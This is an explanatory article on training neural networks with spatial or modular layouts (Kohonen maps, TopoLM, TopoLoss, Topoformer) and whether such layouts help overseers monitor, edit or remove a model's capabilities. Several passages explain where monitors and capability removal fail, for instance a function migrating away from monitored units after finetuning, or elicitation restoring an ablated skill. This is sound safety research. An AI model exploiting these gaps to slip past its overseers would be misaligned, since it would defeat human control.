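# Training Neural Networks for Spatial or Modular Organization, and Whether It Makes Them Easier to Oversee

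## Why the arrangement of units could matter to overseers

Training a neural network for spatial or modular organization means changing the ordinary training procedure so that parts of the network with related functions end up together, either side by side on a map or inside one separable block. Many of the methods come from neuroscience, where researchers wanted models of the cortex, in which neighbouring cells often respond to similar things. AI safety researchers have another use for them. Ordinary training does not give a language model one known place for, say, its knowledge of how to write malicious software. If it did, the people responsible for the model could monitor that place, alter it or remove it.

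### Units, layers and transformers

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of units. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to later layers. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training sets them. A program runs examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that measures how wrong the outputs were) and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Finetuning is further training, after the main run, on a smaller and more specialised body of data.

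Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research that explains networks by their internal workings, describe the residual stream as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which transforms each token's numbers separately. If h is the residual stream on arrival, the layer computes

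h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The MLP block contains a row of hidden units, usually much wider than the residual stream. When researchers talk about a language model's neurons, they mostly mean these units.

### Why position is arbitrary

Nothing in this procedure makes it matter where in its layer a unit stands. Number the hidden units of a layer from 1 to n, and give unit j the incoming weights wⱼ, the bias bⱼ and the outgoing weights aⱼ. For an input x the layer passes on

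a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ),

where σ is the nonlinear function. The order of terms in a sum makes no difference. Swap units 1 and 2, carry their weights along with them, and the output stays the same for every possible x. Hecht-Nielsen pointed this out in 1990, according to *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), and the identity still turns up as a basic fact in current theory, for instance in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026).

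A layer of four hidden units can therefore be arranged in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders without changing the function the network computes. For a layer of 784 units, the number of orders is 784 factorial, which has 1,931 digits. Every order gives the same loss, so training doesn't favor any of them, and the final order depends on the random starting weights.

*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) gives the units in each layer of a language model positions on a 28 by 28 grid, and uses a width of 784 so that the units fill it. It assigns the positions at random, separately for each layer. At that point a position is only a label, and a picture of the grid in operation would look like static. The units are the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, which feed the residual stream, and what each one represents is also arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022)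 points out that one can apply an invertible linear transformation to such outputs and undo it in the weights that read them. The model then behaves identically, but every individual entry means something different. The paper calls this a non-privileged basis. The hidden units of an MLP block do have a privileged basis, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so it at least makes sense to ask what one of them does.

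An ordinary transformer already has some structure, since each unit belongs to a layer and each attention block divides into heads that work in parallel. But in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review attempts to use these built-in divisions and conclude that none of them separates a network into its functional parts, because single units and heads each mix several functions and some representations seem to run across several layers.

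*Topoformer* (2025), a paper on a spatially constrained transformer, says that spatial organization is one way the brain is more "naïvely interpretable" than a deep network. A neurologist who knows where a stroke struck can often guess what the patient has lost. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) explains that this is possible because damage in one spot spares unrelated functions when the cells there serve the same function. This intuition motivates most of the work on spatial layout, but it is an analogy, and it groups together several properties that can occur separately.

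### Maps, structural modules and functional modules

Topographic organization is an arrangement in which units placed near each other on a map respond to similar inputs. A structural module is a group of units more strongly connected to each other than to the rest of the network, which anyone can check from the weights alone. A functional module is a group of units that performs one identifiable job, and the evidence for it is what the network can no longer do when the group is removed. It would help overseers if the wiring determined the function, and Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a small network to test whether it does.

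Béna and Goodman used a network with two modules of 25 units each. Each module saw its own image of a handwritten digit, and the right answer depended on both digits. Idealizing a little, each module needed only one bit from the other, which was whether the other module's digit was odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of the 625 possible links between the modules that were present. Q, a standard score for structural modularity, is then (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when there are no links. They measured functional specialization in several ways, including switching off a module and training a small classifier, called a probe, to read each digit from each module's activations. Even with Q above 0.4, which means fewer than one in nine of the possible links were present, the modules specialized only weakly. Specialization rose sharply only as Q approached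 0.5. It also depended on factors other than the wiring, such as how independent the two digits were and how few units each module had. This is a toy network, and larger ones may behave differently, but it shows that structural modularity does not guarantee functional specialization.

Two tasks can also be separable in a network even when no group of units separates them. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on eleven cognitive tasks. They then looked for a double dissociation between two of the tasks, in which one cut damages task A and spares task B, and another cut does the opposite. Their score weighs the selective damage against the collateral damage. In networks with one type of nonlinear function, groups of units scored 0.59. In networks with another type, they scored 0.00, and a search over all ways of reassigning the units to groups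 raised that only to 0.08. But when the researchers first rotated the activation space, so that each "part" was a set of directions running across many units, the score rose to 0.37, and a more general linear transformation raised it to 0.47. Rearranging the units of a finished network therefore cannot separate functions that share the same units. To put those functions in separate groups of units, a method has to change what the units compute.

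### Superposition

Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues report that units responding to only one thing are rare in large language models. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by overlapping the features. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout.

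Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network. The network compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions, then reconstructed them with a ReLU. When the features were present most of the time, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

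The pentagon arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one feature's direction picks up about 0.31 of a neighbouring feature's value whenever the neighbour is present. The two far corners each contribute −0.81 of their value, and the ReLU can clip a negative reading to zero. If features seldom occur together, these errors are rare, and representing five features with slight noise lowers the loss more than representing two perfectly. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, the network can arrange them so that interference reinforces the signal. Overlap is still awkward for an overseer who wants to edit the network by removing units. Each of the two units takes part in at least four of the five features, however the pentagon is rotated, so removing either unit damages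 at least four features.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and some of the overlap may have simpler causes. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) considers units that fire for the word form "bank" whichever sense it has. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that polysemantic units also appear when there is room for every feature but the features' directions happen to be rotated away from the units. If rotation is the only cause, training could align features with units without losing capacity, but if superposition is the cause, giving a function its own units requires a wider network or fewer functions.

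### What overseers want to do, and how to test it

Researchers already have tools for finding functions in a network that nobody organized. Ablation switches off chosen units or parameters, and the researcher observes what the model can no longer do. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Run a model on a sentence about Paris and on the same sentence about Rome, copy some units' activations from the second run into the first, and if the answer changes from France to Italy, those units carry the information. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It turns the activations h into a much longer list z, rebuilds h from z, and trains to keep down

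(error in rebuilding h)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the entries of z),

where a larger λ forces more entries to zero. The entries often correspond to recognisable concepts even where single units do not.

These tools have limits. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with reconstructions of them from a dictionary of 16 million features. This raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A dictionary also typically has more parameters than the layer it describes, and its features depend on the text used to train it. Dictionaries trained on general web text tend to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have one.

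The criterion for success depends on what the overseer is trying to do. Monitoring requires a signal that shows when the model is using a function. To test the signal, the overseer collects inputs on which the model does and does not use the function, including kinds of input that were not used to find the signal, and counts the misses and false alarms. The signal need not cause anything. Béna and Goodman repeat a remark by the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson that a car's speedometer tracks the speed but does not explain what moves the car. A monitor can work the same way, as long as its signal continues to track the function.

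Editing is more demanding, because it requires changing one behaviour with few side effects. A test of an edit has to cover the target behaviour in new wordings and a broad sample of behaviours that should stay the same. An edit can fail this test even if it targets the right units. Barez and colleagues warn that even a mechanism supported by good causal evidence may not give reliable control, partly because other components can take over the function of a disabled one.

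Removal is the most demanding of these tasks because the capability has to stay gone when someone tries to recover it. This is called elicitation, and it usually involves briefly finetuning the model on relevant examples. A model that fails every question about viruses straight after an ablation may have lost its knowledge, or it may have lost only its access to knowledge that other parameters still store, which a few dozen training steps can restore. But finetuning also teaches, so even a model that never learned the subject would improve somewhat. If the ablated model improves much faster than that model, the removal was incomplete. Removal is one of the main aims of gradient routing, a training rule that uses data labels to decide which parameters each example can update.

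### What a layout has to add

An organized network gives overseers a predetermined place to look for the components that produce a behaviour. In an ordinary network, they have to search for those components after training and again for each new model, and the results are partial. Barez and colleagues say that a typical circuit (a set of components identified as producing a behaviour) explains 60 to 80% of the behaviour's variance. To improve on that, the predetermined location has to be specific, complete and stable, in roughly the senses used in their scheme for judging interpretability claims.

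A place is selective for a behaviour if its units affect that behaviour and little else. Let S be the units in the place, B the behaviour of interest, and s(S, B) the average drop in the model's score on B when the researcher replaces the activations of S with neutral ones. S is selective for B if s(S, B) is large and s(S, C) is close to zero for every other behaviour C that anyone cares about. Without selectivity, a monitor on S raises false alarms and an edit to S damages other behaviours.

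A place is complete if little of the function lies elsewhere. The drop s(S, B) is a poor measure of completeness. It can be small even when S is important, if there is a spare copy elsewhere. It can also be total while most of the knowledge survives in a form that only elicitation would reveal. An incomplete place may still be useful for monitoring if it is active whenever the function is in use, but it is useless for removing the function.

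Stability means that the function stays in the same units after finetuning and on unfamiliar inputs. All the tasks depend on it. For example, a monitor calibrated before finetuning could keep reporting no problems because it reads a patch of units that is no longer involved in the function.

Topographic organization alone guarantees none of these benefits. A smooth map only requires neighbouring units to respond alike, so a patch whose units all perform the same ten unrelated functions would qualify. A single function can also be spread over several patches. Rathi and colleagues found several separate language-selective clusters in TopoLM, as there are in the cortex. Structural modules have a similar limitation, since Béna and Goodman found that dividing a network into modules does not guarantee that each module specializes in a function. Sharkey and colleagues still see a case for networks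 that come "pre-carved", partly because developers would not have to train a model and then take it apart. They add that many attempts to train for interpretable activations have reduced performance and allowed superposition to return. An organized network should therefore be compared with an ordinary one of equal cost, together with the best tools for analysing it after training.

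## Kohonen's self-organizing map and maps added after training

The computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen introduced the self-organizing map in 1982. It is one of the oldest methods for arranging units by what they respond to. The map is a grid of units, usually two-dimensional, that learns from unlabelled examples until units close together on the grid respond to similar inputs. Neuroscientists first used it as a model of the cortex. More recently they have fitted it to trained deep networks, which gives a picture of what a network represents without retraining it.

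### Kohonen's algorithm

Each unit has a fixed position on the grid and a list of weights, one for each number in the input. The weights describe the input that the unit matches best. At each step, the program takes an input x and finds the unit whose weights lie closest to it, the winner. It then moves the weights of the winner and its neighbours on the grid toward x. The rule for a unit with weights w is

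new w = w + L × N × (x − w),

where L is the learning rate and N is the neighbourhood factor, which is 1 for the winner and smaller for units farther away on the grid. A common choice is N = exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance from the winner in grid steps and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

Suppose the input is (1, 0), the learning rate is 0.5 and the winner has weights (0.7, 0.1). The winner moves halfway to the input, to (0.85, 0.05). A unit about one σ away has a neighbourhood factor of roughly 0.6, so it moves 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the way. If its weights are (0.2, 0.4), its difference from the input is (0.8, −0.4), so it moves by (0.24, −0.12) to (0.44, 0.28). The distance between the two units' weights drops from 0.58 to 0.47. The units become alike because they keep moving toward the same inputs, although the rule never compares them with each other.

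The learning rate and the neighbourhood both shrink during training. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, used a 20 by 20 grid and made 100 passes through their data. They started with σ = 10, half the width of the grid, and reduced it steadily toward zero. On the first pass, a unit five steps from the winner has a neighbourhood factor of 0.88, so each input changes a large part of the grid, and these early passes set the overall layout. The factor falls to 0.61 halfway through training and to about 0.000004 after 90 passes, by which point the updates adjust individual units.

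All of the spatial order comes from the neighbourhood factor N. If N were 1 for the winner and 0 for every other unit, the procedure would be an ordinary clustering algorithm. Each unit would settle near the average of the inputs it wins, and its position on the grid would be unrelated to those inputs.

### What the map preserves and where it distorts

In a well-trained map, units next to each other on the grid usually match similar inputs, but similar inputs often land far apart. For example, a single chain of units that covers a square has to wind back and forth, so two points on adjacent turns are close together in the square but far apart along the chain. A flat sheet has the same problem when the inputs vary in more than two dimensions, as the activations of a deep network do. Two distant patches of the map may therefore represent nearly the same thing.

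The map also distorts distances. Adjacent units are always one step apart on the grid, but their weights may be almost identical or, at the border between two clusters, very different. Analysts often colour each unit by how much its weights differ from its neighbours', which makes the borders visible. Area is misleading too, because common kinds of input take up more units than rare ones. If requests for help with a weapon are rare in the data used to fit a map, the map may not have even one unit specific to them.

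### Maps in the cortex and the cost of wiring

The cortex has similar maps. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond best to edges of a particular orientation, and in the 1970s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that in cats the preferred orientation changes smoothly as an electrode moves along the surface. Later imaging revealed pinwheels, points around which the preferred orientations are arranged like the spokes of a wheel. *What, if anything, are topological maps for?* (Wilson and Bednar, 2015) reports that Kohonen's algorithm also produces pinwheels when trained on images of oriented edges. Other parts of the visual system contain patches that respond much more strongly to faces than to other things, and similar patches for bodies and scenes.

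The leading explanation for these maps is that they shorten the brain's wiring. In *Maps in the Brain*, Chklovskii and Koulakov (2004) imagine scrambling the neurons in a region while preserving every connection between them. The circuit would work as before, just as a network layer does when its units swap places, but it would need longer connections, which take up space, use energy and delay signals. They argue that if evolution selected the layout at all, it must have done so based on wiring length.

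In their simplest model, each neuron responds mainly to the left eye or mainly to the right and has eight connections. If four connections go to neurons of the same eye and four to neurons of the other, a mixed "salt and pepper" layout uses the least wire. If five go to the same eye and three to the other, stripes use less wire than the mixed layout. The full theory predicts that stripes break up into patches where one eye's share of the neurons falls below 40%, which is roughly where the change occurs in macaques.

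Chklovskii and Koulakov also use the argument in reverse. If the layout minimizes wiring, neuroscientists can use a map, which is fairly easy to measure, to infer connections, which are hard to trace. That inference depends on long wires being a disadvantage. In an ordinary artificial network, connecting units at opposite corners of a grid is no worse than connecting neighbours, so the layout has no such link to the circuit unless someone builds one in.

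Wilson and Bednar object that the wiring theory assumes a map-like organization instead of explaining it. In the model of the two eyes, for example, stripes are efficient only because neurons already favour connections with others that serve the same eye. They also argue that Kohonen's algorithm doesn't show that maps are useful. It explains how a brain could acquire a suitable range of feature detectors from experience, but clustering algorithms with no neighbourhood produce realistic detectors too. They conclude that the spatial pattern may be a by-product of development.

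### The dispute over cortical columns

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about cortical columns, which are vertical groups of neurons with similar responses. Vernon Mountcastle introduced the idea in the 1950s, and many researchers came to see the column as the basic unit of the cortex. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the concept, quotes Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams, who in a 2005 review marking the idea's fiftieth anniversary came to "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function".

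Much of their evidence, which Haueis and Margulies (2026) summarize in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, comes from comparing animals. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined had no eye-dominance columns, and others had them in only part of the primary visual cortex, yet their vision was intact. Rats and squirrels have no orientation columns, although individual neurons in their visual cortex are sharply tuned to orientation. Some rodents have barrels, clusters of neurons that each correspond to a whisker, but cats have whiskers and no barrels.

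Others still defend the column. *Columnar connectome* points out that a column's tens of thousands of neurons, though not identical, share a preference and respond together to a suitable stimulus, a response that several recording methods can detect. The two positions are partly compatible. Haueis and Margulies think neuroscientists should stop treating the column as a universal building block, but they accept that columns exist and that the concept is still useful for other purposes, such as studying how columns evolved.

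An orderly layout can help an overseer even if it doesn't benefit the system that has it. A researcher can use a pattern in a cat's brain to decide where to put an electrode, even if the pattern does nothing for the cat. The comparison between species is more troubling, because it shows that a brain can have a capacity without having a map of it. Rats can distinguish orientations even though they have no orientation map. Similarly, if a map of a neural network had no patch for some dangerous skill, that would be poor evidence that the network lacks the skill.

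### Fitting a map to a trained network

Doshi and Konkle fitted their map to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They ran 50,000 photographs through the trained network and recorded each one's 4,096 activations in the layer just before the output. They then trained the map on these activations with Kohonen's algorithm, keeping AlexNet's weights fixed. To find a map unit's response to a new picture, they multiplied each of the picture's activations by the unit's corresponding weight and added up the products.

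The resulting map separated animals from inanimate objects along one axis and small things from big things along the other. It contained a cluster of units selective for faces, mostly inside the animal zone, and another for scenes, mostly inside the object zone. The human visual cortex is arranged the same way. Maps fitted to raw pixels or to an untrained AlexNet lacked the large-scale zones, so the zones depend on what AlexNet learned and not on the algorithm alone.

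The labels given to regions of the map can also be misleading. Doshi and Konkle tested the map with pictures distorted until people could no longer recognise the objects, though texture and rough form remained. The map of animal and object preferences stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93, so the "animal" zone was responding largely to texture and rough form. Labels also depend on which categories are compared. The map seemed to have no region for bodies until the researchers left faces out of the comparison, and the body units then appeared in the same place as the face units.

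Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) took a similar approach in *Principles governing the topological organization of object selectivities in ventral temporal cortex*. They compressed AlexNet's final output to four numbers per picture before fitting the map. They also kept the neighbourhood width, σ, constant at 6.2 grid steps instead of shrinking it. They chose this value to match an estimate of how far neurons in the human temporal lobe extend sideways, about 2.7 millimetres. The map developed patches for faces, bodies, places and objects, in an arrangement that looked similar to the human one.

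Zhang and colleagues found that changing only the width, σ, changed the layout. At σ = 0.1 the units formed a disordered mixture. Larger values produced many pinwheels, and the largest produced a single pinwheel that filled the map. The researcher's choice of width therefore helps determine how many regions a viewer sees.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their map with 482 neurons from monkeys. Objects that evoked similar responses in the map tended to do so in the neurons too, with a correlation of 0.63. This is further evidence that their model resembles the brain, but it has little to do with the layout. The calculation ignores where the map's units are, so shuffling them at random would give the same correlation.

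A fitted map still gives a good overview of a network, and it can show differences that a researcher might not have thought to test for. For example, the human visual cortex has one zone for animals of all sizes, but Doshi and Konkle's map separated big animals from small ones. They found the same separation when they checked AlexNet's activations directly, so the map had shown a real difference between the network and the brain.

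### Why a fitted map cannot disentangle the network

Fitting a map does not reduce AlexNet's capability, because the output layer still takes the original 4,096 activations as input and no part of AlexNet uses the map. For the same reason, the map gives no control over AlexNet, and deleting every unit in the map's animal zone would not stop AlexNet from recognising dogs. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) criticise adding maps after training because it leaves the network's representations unchanged, so the network gains none of the functional benefits they attribute to topography, such as a more compact representation.

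An overseer could try to carry the deletion back into the network. If h is the list of AlexNet's activations and w is the list of a map unit's weights, the overseer can remove the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w.

The edit sets the map unit's response to zero. But w usually has nonzero entries for many of AlexNet's units, so the edit disturbs all of those units. It also changes the response of any other map unit, with weights v, by (v·w) / (w·w) times the response the overseer removed. This fraction is close to 1 for units near each other on the map, because the algorithm made their weights similar. That similarity makes the map readable, but it also makes it harder to remove one unit's function without affecting its neighbours'.

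The map's units also don't match what an overseer would want to separate. Each unit's weights describe a typical whole input, and most inputs combine several features. Suppose the inputs are objects with one of ten shapes and one of ten colours. If the map has enough units, they will tend to represent the hundred combinations, whereas a disentangled description needs only twenty features, ten for shape and ten for colour. A sparse autoencoder is better suited to this because it can describe one input with several active features.

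Another option is to rearrange the network's own units on the grid until units with similar responses are neighbours. But as Saha and colleagues showed with recurrent networks, rearranging units after training cannot separate functions that use the same units.

Monitoring is a more realistic use. An overseer could fit a map to a language model's activations and watch for activity in a region associated with, say, writing malicious code. However, the map contains only information already in the activations, so a probe trained on the activations to detect malicious code has access to at least as much information. The map is more useful when the overseer has no labelled examples and wants to explore the activations.

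Every input has a winner, even one unlike anything in the data used to fit the map, so an overseer using this kind of monitor should also record how far the input lies from the winner's weights.

### Letting the layout shape the features

Two related methods let the layout influence what the map's units compute. One is a topographic version of independent component analysis. The standard version looks for features whose values are as statistically independent as possible, and the topographic version relaxes this requirement for neighbours, so that nearby units can be strongly active at the same times. In a simple form, its loss takes the square root of the summed squared activations within each neighbourhood and adds up the results. A separate constraint stops all the activations from shrinking to zero. If two units both have an activation of 1, the loss is √(1 + 1) = 1.41 when they share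 a neighbourhood and 1 + 1 = 2 when they don't. Training therefore adjusts the units' weights until features that tend to occur together are neighbours. Unlike neighbours in Kohonen's map, these units don't need to have similar weights.

A topographic variational autoencoder applies the same idea to a network that compresses its input into a set of random variables and then reconstructs the input from them. Neighbouring variables share part of what determines their size, so they tend to be large together. According to Doshi and Konkle, Keller and colleagues also trained a version on features from a finished AlexNet and reported a region for bodies, which Doshi and Konkle did not. The spatial pressure shaped only the added layer's features, because AlexNet had already finished learning. To reorganize the network's own units, researchers have to apply that pressure while the network is training,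 usually by adding a spatial term to its loss.

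## Training deep networks with units laid out on a sheet

Researchers who want a network's own units to form a map give each unit a fixed position on a sheet before training starts. Most then add a term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + α × spatial loss.

The task loss measures how wrong the outputs are, the spatial loss measures how badly the units' properties fit their positions, and α sets how much the spatial loss counts. The units' positions on the sheet stay fixed, and training adjusts their weights until each unit computes something that fits in with what its neighbours compute.

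### Neighbours that respond alike

The topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN) began as a model of the part of the monkey visual cortex that recognizes objects. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) reported that the network developed regions for faces and objects resembling the monkey's, and suggested that pressure to shorten wiring might explain the layout in both. Early versions organized only the last few layers. *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders* (Keller, Gao and Welling, 2021) rebuilt one of these versions to compare with its own model. The rebuilt version placed the units on an even grid instead of scattering them at random, and the loss worked equally well.

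Eshed Margalit and colleagues extended the method to early and late layers in 2024. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues reused their approach in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) to plan electrical stimulation of monkeys' brains. The network is a ResNet-18, a standard image-processing architecture. It is trained without labels to produce similar activations for two distorted versions of the same photograph and different activations for different photographs.

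To compute the spatial loss, the program samples small neighbourhoods on each layer's sheet and picks pairs of units from them. For each pair, it calculates a nearness score, 1 / (distance + 1), and the correlation r between the two units' activations across a batch of images. This correlation ranges from −1, when the activations move in opposite directions, to 1, when they rise and fall together. The spatial loss is 1 minus the correlation between the pairs' r values and their nearness scores, so it is lowest when the pairs that respond most alike are also the closest together.

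The trained networks had smooth orientation maps with pinwheels in their early layers and patches for particular categories in the deepest one. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) extended the method to video and obtained maps of motion direction like those in MT, a motion-sensitive area of the primate cortex. These maps may be partly due to the units' starting arrangement. Truong and Hasson (2025) report in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity* that Margalit and colleagues arranged the units by how similarly they responded in a pretrained network before fixing their positions.

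### TopoLM's loss, worked through

TopoLM, the language model with 28 by 28 sheets, has random positions and almost the same loss. For each layer, Rathi and colleagues use

SL = 0.5 × (1 − corr(r, d)),

where r lists the correlations between pairs of units and d lists the inverses of the distances between them. The factor of 0.5 keeps the loss between 0 and 1.

Suppose units A, B and C stand in a row, one step apart. The distances for the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C are 1, 1 and 2, so the inverse distances are 1, 1 and 0.5. If the response correlations for these pairs are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, their correlation with the inverse distances is 0.96, and the loss is 0.5 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.02. If A and C are instead the most similar pair, with response correlations of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8, the correlation with the inverse distances is −0.72 and the loss is 0.86. A layout with no order would have a loss of about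 0.5.

Dividing the first set of correlations by ten, to get 0.08, 0.06 and 0.01, gives the same loss of 0.02. A low loss therefore only requires responses to become less similar with distance, so even neighbours needn't respond very similarly.

A sheet of 784 units has 306,936 pairs. To save computation, Rathi and colleagues sample five square neighbourhoods per sheet for each batch of text, each reaching five steps from its centre. A neighbourhood has at most 121 units and 7,260 pairs. The program never compares units more than ten steps apart, so two distant patches can respond alike without raising the loss. This may be why TopoLM has several language-selective clusters instead of one.

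Shuffling positions between layers prevents the model from forming one map and repeating it in layer after layer. The model could do this if entry 17, for example, had the same position on every sheet, because each block's 784 outputs are added to the residual stream entry by entry. When Rathi and colleagues trained a version without shuffling, a single pattern spread through the whole network. With shuffling, a pattern that is smooth on one sheet looks like noise on the next, so each layer has to develop its own map.

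The value of α, 2.5, was chosen after some searching, because lower values produced maps that were too weak and higher values made the model worse at predicting text.

### Noun and verb clusters

To look for clusters, Rathi and colleagues gave TopoLM nouns and verbs from a brain-scanning study. For each unit, they calculated a t-value, the difference between its average responses to verbs and to nouns divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Units that responded more strongly to verbs tended to be next to each other, as did those that responded more strongly to nouns.

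They measured the clustering with Moran's I, a statistic that geographers also use:

I = (N / W) × [sum over all i and j of wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − m)(xⱼ − m)] / [sum over all i of (xᵢ − m)²].

Here xᵢ is the t-value of unit i, m is the average t-value and N is the number of units. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. In TopoLM, a unit's neighbours are the eight units around it.

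When half the units have the value +1 (verbs) and half have −1 (nouns), Moran's I simplifies to the share of neighbouring pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. In a row of eight units, the order VVVVNNNN has six agreeing pairs and one disagreeing pair, so I = 5/7 = 0.71. VVNNVVNN scores 0.14, and strict alternation scores −1. A random arrangement on a large sheet scores about 0.

TopoLM scored 0.48 for clustering, and an otherwise identical model trained without the spatial loss scored 0.11. Both figures are for individual units, before the smoothing that Rathi and colleagues use to imitate a brain scanner. With a second set of words, TopoLM scored 0.80 when the nouns and verbs were concrete, such as "goose" and "knit", and 0.23 when they were abstract, such as "clue" and "heal". The model without the spatial loss scored 0.11 and 0.12. TopoLM's training included no labels for part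 of speech or concreteness, so the spatial loss made visible a distinction that the model had learned from text.

### Neighbours with similar weights

TopoLoss, a method from Deb and colleagues, compares units' incoming weights rather than their responses. Each row of a layer's weight matrix holds one unit's incoming weights. TopoLoss arranges the rows in a grid as close to square as possible, with one unit at each position and its weights stacked underneath. A horizontal slice through the resulting block contains the weights from one input to every unit on the sheet.

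The program blurs each slice by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the slice and the blurred copy, which is 1 if they have the same pattern. The spatial loss is the negative of the average cosine similarity, so training raises the similarity. For example, if a slice has only six units in a row and a simple blur replaces each group of three with its average, the blur leaves the weights (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) unchanged, and their similarity is 1. The same weights in the order (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) become (0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33), and the similarity is 0.75.

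Deb and colleagues compare the blur to the pruning of connections in a developing brain, which they describe as removing noise, though TopoLoss deletes no weights. In their language models, they applied TopoLoss to the first layer of each MLP block, so the sheet holds the block's hidden units, whereas TopoLM's sheets hold block outputs. In their image models, each position holds a convolutional filter, a small set of weights applied across the whole image. They report that the image models reproduced the cortex's regions for categories such as faces and its broader zones for size and animacy. For the language models, they looked at how much surrounding text affects each unit, a property that also varies across the brain's language areas.

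*Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) uses the name "TopoLoss" for a different penalty, the sum of squared differences between the weights of adjacent units. Halving every weight in the layer cuts this penalty to a quarter without making the map more orderly, but has no effect on the cosine version, which ignores scale.

If two units have equal biases, similar weights limit how much their responses to any input can differ. With weights w and v, their sums for an input x differ by at most the distance between w and v times the length of x. This limit holds even for kinds of input that never appeared in training, but two units that merely responded alike on the training data could respond quite differently to something new.

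Truong and Hasson compared the two approaches in small image classifiers with a sheet of 121 units. One loss penalized differences between immediate neighbours' responses, and the other penalized differences between their weights. The weight loss produced smooth maps. The response loss did not, and its maps had negative values of Moran's I. Training had lowered the response loss by making some pairs of units nearly identical while leaving the units around them unrelated. At the strongest setting on handwritten digits, 21% of all pairs had correlations close to 1, compared with 12% under the weight loss. Although the weight loss did not measure responses, neighbours' responses were more similar on average under it than under the response loss.

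Such pairs would not satisfy the losses of TDANN and TopoLM, which require a gradual decline because they compare near pairs with more distant ones. When Truong and Hasson tried a loss of that type, it produced very different maps from the neighbours-only version. Responses can also become too similar. In one case in the journal version, *Beyond topography* (2026), the neighbours-only response loss made units across the entire grid strongly correlated.

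### Limiting the connections

None of these losses measures the length of connections. Rathi and colleagues use similar responses among neighbouring units as a convenient proxy for short wiring. But TopoLM's units can still connect to any others, so we can learn little about its circuits from its maps.

Other methods make connections depend on distance. In 1992, Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan penalized each weight in proportion to the distance between the units it joined, and adjacent units came to respond similarly. The interactive topographic network, which Nicholas Blauch and colleagues published in 2022, also penalizes connections between distant units. It models the later stages of the visual cortex with recurrent layers, in which units feed back to one another. Under such a penalty, training keeps a long connection only if it lowers the task loss by more than the penalty it adds,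 so the units' positions give some information about how they are connected.

*Topoformer* restricts connections inside a transformer's attention blocks and needs no spatial loss. In ordinary attention, each token has three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. To decide how much one token should draw on another's value, the model multiplies the first token's query by the second's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Topoformer puts the entries on a grid and multiplies each key entry by the sum of all the query entries near it. With three entries in a row and a reach of one step, the score changes from

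q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + q₃k₃

to

(q₁ + q₂)k₁ + (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)k₂ + (q₂ + q₃)k₃.

The sums that multiply k₁ and k₂ share most of their terms, so training tends to push both key entries in the same direction. The paper calls this spatial querying. In matrix form, QKᵀ becomes QMKᵀ, where M has a 1 for each pair of query and key entries that are close enough and a 0 for every other pair.

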